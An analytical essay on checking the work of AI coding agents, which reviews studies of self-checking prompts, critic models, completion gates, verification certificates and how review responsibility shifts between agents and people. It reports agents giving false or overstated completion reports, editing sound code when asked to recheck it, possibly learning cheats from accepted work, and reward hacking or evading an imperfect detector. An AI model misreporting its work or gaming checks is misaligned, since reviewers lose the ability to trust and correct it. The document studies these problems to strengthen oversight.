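An agent's habits come mainly from training, so any lasting loss of care would probably appear between one version of a model and the next. This could happen if a developer trained a new model on work that reviewers had accepted, including faults they had missed. Vaid considers it an open question whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misbehaviour.

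Such a habit would also appear in every copy of the model. Among 100 machinists, some probably measure every shaft even when inspectors will check it, but 100 copies of one model are likely to skip the same test. In Deming's terms, their carelessness would be a common cause of defects, which only the model's developer can remove.

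## How can agent work be checked without moving responsibility to the reviewer?

Coding agents left to themselves do little checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* reports on seven models given command-line tasks. After a round of editing, the agents ran a recognisable check before editing again or stopping only 6% to 14% of the time. A builder can press the agent to check more, or have another model check the work.

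The researchers compared 17 ways of doing this on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source projects. Without added checking, the seven models, which included versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

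The simplest designs add a few lines to the agent's initial instructions, telling it to run what it has made instead of rereading it. Other designs remind the agent to do this while it works, for example after each edit. A completion gate sends the agent back to check its work again when it tries to finish. In the remaining designs, a second model, called the critic, tests the work and lists faults for the agent to fix.

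| Added checking | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gate | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 times |
| Independent critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

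The best completion gate did almost as well as the best critic on SWE-bench Verified, so self-checking can work. But the gates that rejected the agent's work raised costs by roughly 50% to 75%, partly because they sent every agent the same message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, even if the agent had already solved it.

An agent that looks for faults in good work can damage it. After another gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck a web server it had set up, the agent left test text on the pages and failed the task. It had passed the same task in a run without the gate. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that agents asked to review a change with no defect in it usually edited the code anyway.

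A critic can show an agent a specific fault and leave the agent to correct it. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing a network address. It wrongly assumed that the address always comes before the date. Working alone, it passed all 39 tests it ran but failed the task. In a run with a critic, it made the same mistake, but the critic tried a line where the date came before the address, got no match, and sent the agent that line. The agent corrected the pattern and passed.

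A builder who relies on self-checking alone can therefore expect a modest gain on average, and possibly a loss with some models. Each model made fewer than 100 attempts per benchmark under each design, so differences of a few points for a single model may be due to chance. The critic's advantage on Terminal-Bench is more convincing because it appears in the average for all four critic designs.

The critic improved the final work but probably not first-pass yield, because the agent received its feedback only after trying to finish. The critic was instructed not to change the work, so repairs were left to the agent that produced it. In the standard design, though, the harness accepted the agent's next version without another review. A second round of review raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, so the first repair was not always enough.

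### What should come with finished work?

A reviewer usually starts from the agent's own report, which may be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported.

Often the agent had done real work but overstated the result. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with and told the user that it should start normally, but the real program hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have said that the test succeeded with a stand-in and that startup in the real program had not yet been checked.

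They recommend that a claim of success specify the version of the work it refers to, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and what remains unverified. For the log search, an agent could attach the lines it tested and write, "Works when the address comes first. Other orders not verified." An agent that hadn't noticed its assumption might leave out the second sentence, but a reviewer could still see from the attached lines that none had the date first.

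A company can return work that lacks this evidence before anyone reviews it in detail. Responsibility often moves to the reviewer when he has to do the first check, and returning the work early avoids this. The harness should attach the test output directly, because an agent's summary of a test can be as wrong as its summary of the code.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a much more thorough version in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. One model breaks the finished work into claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot redefine the task as only the part it has done. Other models then propose, run and review a check for each requirement. An ordinary program combines the results into a certificate that lists the evidence. If the models could not carry out a reliable check, the certificate marks the point as "not verified" instead of assuming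 the agent got it right.

They also gave an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna the verifier's objections while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the verifier, and 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems, compared with 8. It also succeeded on 45 of 50 tasks that involved triggering a known software flaw, up from 37. But the work took about ten times as long, and they did not test the agent alone with the same amount of computing.

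A certificate can still be wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. It ranked the documents wrongly, and the verifier approved its answer after comparing it with that same ranking. When Sun and colleagues used a stronger model in the verifier's roles, it gave only partial approval. But both models approved a failed database recovery after checking it against the database the agent had repaired.

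### Where does a rejected task go?

Suppose a company's agents write log searches every week, and a reviewer rejects one because its pattern misses lines that start with the date. He could fix it himself in two minutes, and that may be the quickest way to finish the task, but the person who set the agent to work may then never learn that it failed.

Reviewers sometimes make such repairs. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 changes by agents that projects had accepted. Reviewers had added their own corrections to 28 of them and sent another 28 back for the agent to revise, while 288 showed neither. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that about 70% of the confirmed later fixes to agents' accepted changes came from the same agent that made the change.

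Sending the pattern back keeps the repair with the producer, but an agent without memory can make the same mistake on Monday. To prevent that, someone has to change something that lasts beyond the task:

- The instructions could say that dates and addresses may come in any order.
- The shared tests could include a line with the date first, so that a pattern with this mistake fails before anyone reviews it.
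- A tool could extract dates correctly, so that agents no longer write their own patterns.
- The model's developer could train the next version on cases like this one.

Changing the instructions is the easiest of these and probably the least reliable. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections that users had given coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in later tasks. The models met 32% of the users' requirements without seeing the corrections and 55% with the full list of rules. Turning the rules into checks that ran while the agent worked raised this to 70%. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it.

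Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a similar experience at OpenAI, where a team was building a product entirely from agent-written code. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up "AI slop", and could not keep up. It began to turn review comments and bugs into documentation and, where that was not enough, wrote automated rules whose error messages give the agent instructions for fixing the problem. One enormous instruction file had failed because it crowded out the task and soon went out of date.

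When an agent failed, OpenAI's engineers asked what capability was missing instead of telling it to try harder. This fits Deming's view that most defects come from the system. But OpenAI was describing its own product, and Lopopolo gives no defect rates. *Fixed or Deleted?* has firmer evidence for automated rules. When a checking tool showed agents where they had broken a project's design rules, the share of violations they repaired rose by 43 to 48 percentage points.

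*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft where the engineer who receives a review comment decides which of these changes to make. If the mistake could plausibly happen again elsewhere, she adds a rule to a file that every agent reads and notes the comment that prompted it. The team tracked nine kinds of mistake after writing rules against them and saw none recur.

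That is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one team, with no comparison group and only 11 recorded sessions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty count 74 opportunities for a mistake to recur by adding up the later sessions for each rule, but some of those sessions may have given the agent no chance to repeat the mistake.

I think they are right to make the engineer who submitted the work the owner of the problem. She already answers for the work and knows what she asked the agent to do. If the reviewer had to prevent the next defect as well as catch this one, he would be in the position of Juran's chief inspector. The engineer's name should stay on the problem until the change is in place and the mistake has stopped. She cannot retrain the model, but she can report the fault to its developer and add a test in the meantime.

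### An illustration with 1,000 tasks

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents hand over 1,000 tasks a week and 12% are defective. Reviewers catch 80% of the 120 defective tasks, so they send back 96 and miss 24. If they only have those 96 repaired, they should expect the same numbers next week.

| What the company does | Defective at handover | Caught in review | Escapes | First-pass yield |
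|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs what reviewers catch | 120 | 96 | 24 | 88% |
| Removes the cause of 40% of defects | 72 | about 58 | about 14 | 92.8% |
| Raises the catch rate to 90% | 120 | 108 | 12 | 88% |

Better reviewing lets slightly fewer defects escape than removing the cause does, so a company that counted only escapes would choose better reviewing. But every week the agents would still produce defective work on 120 tasks, and the company would have to pay for the extra reviewing.

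If each rejected task takes half an hour to send back, repair and review again, removing the cause saves about 19 hours a week. An engineer who spent 40 hours finding and removing it would recover the time in just over two weeks. If the company then also improved its reviewing to a 90% catch rate, about 7 escapes would remain.

The figure of 14 escapes is correct only if reviewers catch the removed kind of defect as often as any other. That may not be true, because companies mostly learn about causes from the defects that reviewers catch. If reviewers had been catching all 48 of the removed defects, removing their cause would halve the number of rejected tasks but leave all 24 escapes. The catch rate would also drop from 80% to 67%, because the defects that were easiest to catch would be gone. To reduce escapes, the company also has to trace the causes of defects that users report.

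### Signs that responsibility is moving to reviewers

First-pass yield is the most direct measure, but it varies by chance. With 1,000 independent tasks a week and a true yield of 88%, almost every week will fall between about 85% and 91%. One week at 87% means little, but several in a row below 85% need an explanation. The cause could be harder tasks or a new model, so the company should compare similar tasks before concluding that builders are taking less care.

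A reviewer's own corrections also have to count as rejections in the records. If he quietly fixes 50 tasks a week and approves them, the yield will look 5 percentage points better than it is. A reviewer who has stopped reading closely also inflates the yield, because he approves defects. Someone else can detect this by rechecking a random sample of approved work, though only slowly. In the illustration, 24 of the 904 tasks that reviewers approve at first are defective, so a sample of 50 would contain only one or two defective tasks.

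Reviewers could record a cause for each of the 96 tasks they send back, to check whether anyone is learning from the rejections. If 40 of those causes were already on the list a month ago, somebody either never made the promised change or made one that didn't work. More rounds of review per task can also be a warning. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

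The company should also track the share of work that arrives without evidence of checking, including work that turns out to be correct. If that share rises while the number of escaped defects stays level, reviewers are probably doing the checking that agents or their builders used to do. Empty paperwork can easily satisfy this measure, and training an agent to attach evidence could lead to reward hacking if nobody reads the evidence. Reviewers can repeat a few of the recorded checks each week to see whether they get the same results.

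### When must an independent check stay?

Work that could do severe harm can be worth checking even when its first-pass yield is high. Suppose an agent's mistake could destroy a customer database and cost $1 million, and a $20 check would catch it. By Deming's rule, the check is worthwhile if the mistake happens more than once in 50,000 tasks.

The company would need a very long record without such a mistake to show that the risk is lower than that. After 1,000 tasks without one, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show the rate is below 1 in 50,000, it would need about 150,000 tasks without one. At 1,000 tasks a week, that would take almost three years, and the company would probably have changed models several times by then.

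An independent check is also necessary when an agent's tests may repeat the mistakes in its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept faulty ones with errors that were fairly hard to expose. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of the code detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem.

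Writing the tests first therefore helps, but in this deliberately difficult set even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests reflect what she wanted. Having AI write the tests as well therefore changes her work without reducing it.

A second model may not be independent either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the producer will share its blind spots unless it has an outside specification to check against. The harness study gives this mixed support. Its critic was a Qwen model, yet critics improved Qwen3.7-Max's results on Terminal-Bench by an average of about 15 points, more than any other agent's. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only about 1 point. The critic always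 had the task's requirements and could run the work, so a related model with an outside standard can evidently find some faults that the producer missed.

Agents that may misreport their work need a check that does not rely on their own reports. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should spend more time checking claims of success than admissions of failure.

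Automatic detection can reduce that work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and about 91% of its alarms were correct. They warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it. For important claims, a reviewer still needs test results and logs that the agent could not have edited.
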